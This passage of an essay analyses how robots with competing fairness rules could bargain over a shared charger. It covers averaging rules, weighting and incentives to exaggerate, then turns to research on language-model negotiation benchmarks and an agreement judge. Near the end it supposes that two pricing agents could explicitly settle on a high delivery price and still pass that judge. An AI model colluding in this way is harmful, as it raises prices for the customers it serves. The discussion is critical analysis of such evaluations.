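| Equal split | 20, 20, 20 | 60, 20, 40 | 120 | 20 |

The average gives a total of 136 points, halfway between the two rules' totals of 102 and 170, and gives the worst-off robot 15 points, halfway between 0 and 30. The robots could also alternate between the rules each day, which gives the same averages. Alternating would be better if B needs its full 30 minutes to finish a round, because B would then finish every other day instead of never.

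But A and B can both do better than the average. If A gets 34.5 minutes, B 17 and C 8.5, the total is higher, as A's rule requires, and the worst-off robots have more, as B's rule requires. A and B also each gain points, but at the expense of C, whose points fall from 28 to 17 even though both rules take its interests into account. The two delivery firms did well at the shops' expense in much the same way. C's owner needs to take part in the negotiation even if C has no rule to defend.

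If the owners bargain over their interests instead of their rules, and nobody charges until they agree, the Nash solution is the equal split, which neither A nor B proposed. Contractualism can therefore give different answers depending on whether the parties bargain over their principles or only their interests.

### Why equal weights?

Giving each rule half the weight is not clearly neutral, because the split depends on whether the owners count robots or rules. If C also adopts maximin and every robot has one vote, maximin gets two-thirds of the weight. A then gets about 25 minutes, B 20 and C 15. If every rule has one vote, C's choice makes no difference. An owner can gain weight under the first method by registering more robots, or under the second by inventing slight variations on a favourite rule.

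Levine and colleagues suggest that giving everyone's welfare equal weight might be a reasonable default, with other weights where a system's function calls for them. At the charger, equal weights would decide the whole dispute in A's favour, because adding up points with equal weights is the greatest-total rule. They also suggest that the parties could bargain over the weights. That may be easier than bargaining over every hour of charging, but the parties would still need to agree on how to bargain.

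Giving the rules equal weight is probably best defended as a truce. Neither owner can show that the other's rule is wrong, both would lose if the charger stood idle, and an even split is an obvious compromise. The defence is weaker when one of the rules is unreasonable. For example, a rule that gave B the whole hour, including 30 minutes it can't use, would not deserve half the weight.

### Whether it pays to adopt an extreme rule

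Averaging also gives owners a reason to exaggerate their views. Suppose A's owner thinks the robots should share the hour in proportion to need, and B's owner favours an equal split. Each owner can state their true view or a more extreme one that suits their robot better. The table gives the minutes A and B would each get under an average of the two stated rules.

| | B states equal split | B states maximin |
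|---|---|---|
| A states proportion to need | 25, 19 | 21, 24 |
| A states greatest total | 35, 10 | 31, 15 |

Whatever the other states, A gains 10 minutes by exaggerating and B gains 5. Both will therefore exaggerate, and B ends up with 15 minutes instead of the 19 it would get if both were sincere. An owner can also build a robot that sincerely holds the extreme rule, so inspecting its software would reveal no lie.

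One remedy is to take the middle proposal instead of the average. This works if the dispute is about a single number and at least three parties propose one. Suppose the robots are choosing how many minutes to reserve for the worst-off, and A proposes 0, C proposes 10 and B proposes 20. The average and the middle proposal are both 10. If B raises its proposal to 30, the average rises to 13.3, but the middle proposal stays at 10.

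Another remedy is to hold each robot to its stated rule for a long time. Suppose that on the next day a minute is worth 3 points to B and 1 to A, everything else stays the same, and A states the greatest-total rule on both days. Maximin would now give B only about 11 minutes, because B needs so little time to catch up with the others. If B has to keep to maximin, it earns about 76 points over the two days. It would have earned 90 by adopting A's rule on both days, and 105 by switching from maximin to A's rule overnight. A binding choice therefore prevents a robot from gaining by picking whichever rule suits the day, but it does little to restrain an owner whose robot is always in the same position.

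### Language models that negotiate

Language models can discuss reasons and make offers in ordinary language, so they could in principle both argue and bargain. Researchers have begun to study this directly. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) measures language-model agents against two classic results in bargaining theory, Nash's solution and a model that Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982. In Rubinstein's model, two parties take turns to propose a division, and each round of delay makes an agreement worth less to them. If the parties value the next round at δ₁ and δ₂ times the present one, the first to propose gets a share of

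(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂).

If two robots are dividing an hour and both have a patience value of 0.9, the first gets about 32 minutes and the second 28. If the second robot is less patient, with a value of 0.8, the first gets 43 minutes and the second 17. A robot with a nearly empty battery is likely to be the less patient one, so it would get less time because it needs the charge sooner. An agent that meets this benchmark is a competent bargainer, but its score isn't evidence that it bargains fairly.

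*Learning to Negotiate* (2026) comes closer to a conflict of values. It trains language models on 25 pairs of opposed personas that must agree on an answer to a user's request. One persona puts personal gain and convenience above everything, another wants the plan carried out as fast as possible, and another wants a plan for every contingency. A second model judges whether the two have explicitly agreed on the same practical plan. Its instructions allow it to answer yes once they have settled the main direction, even if they are still discussing minor details.

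That seems reasonable for advice to a user, but it would be too loose for the charger, where A and B might agree to share the hour and still be 20 minutes apart on how to split it. The judge's test also covers only whether the two sides agree, so two pricing agents that explicitly settled on the high price for deliveries would pass it.
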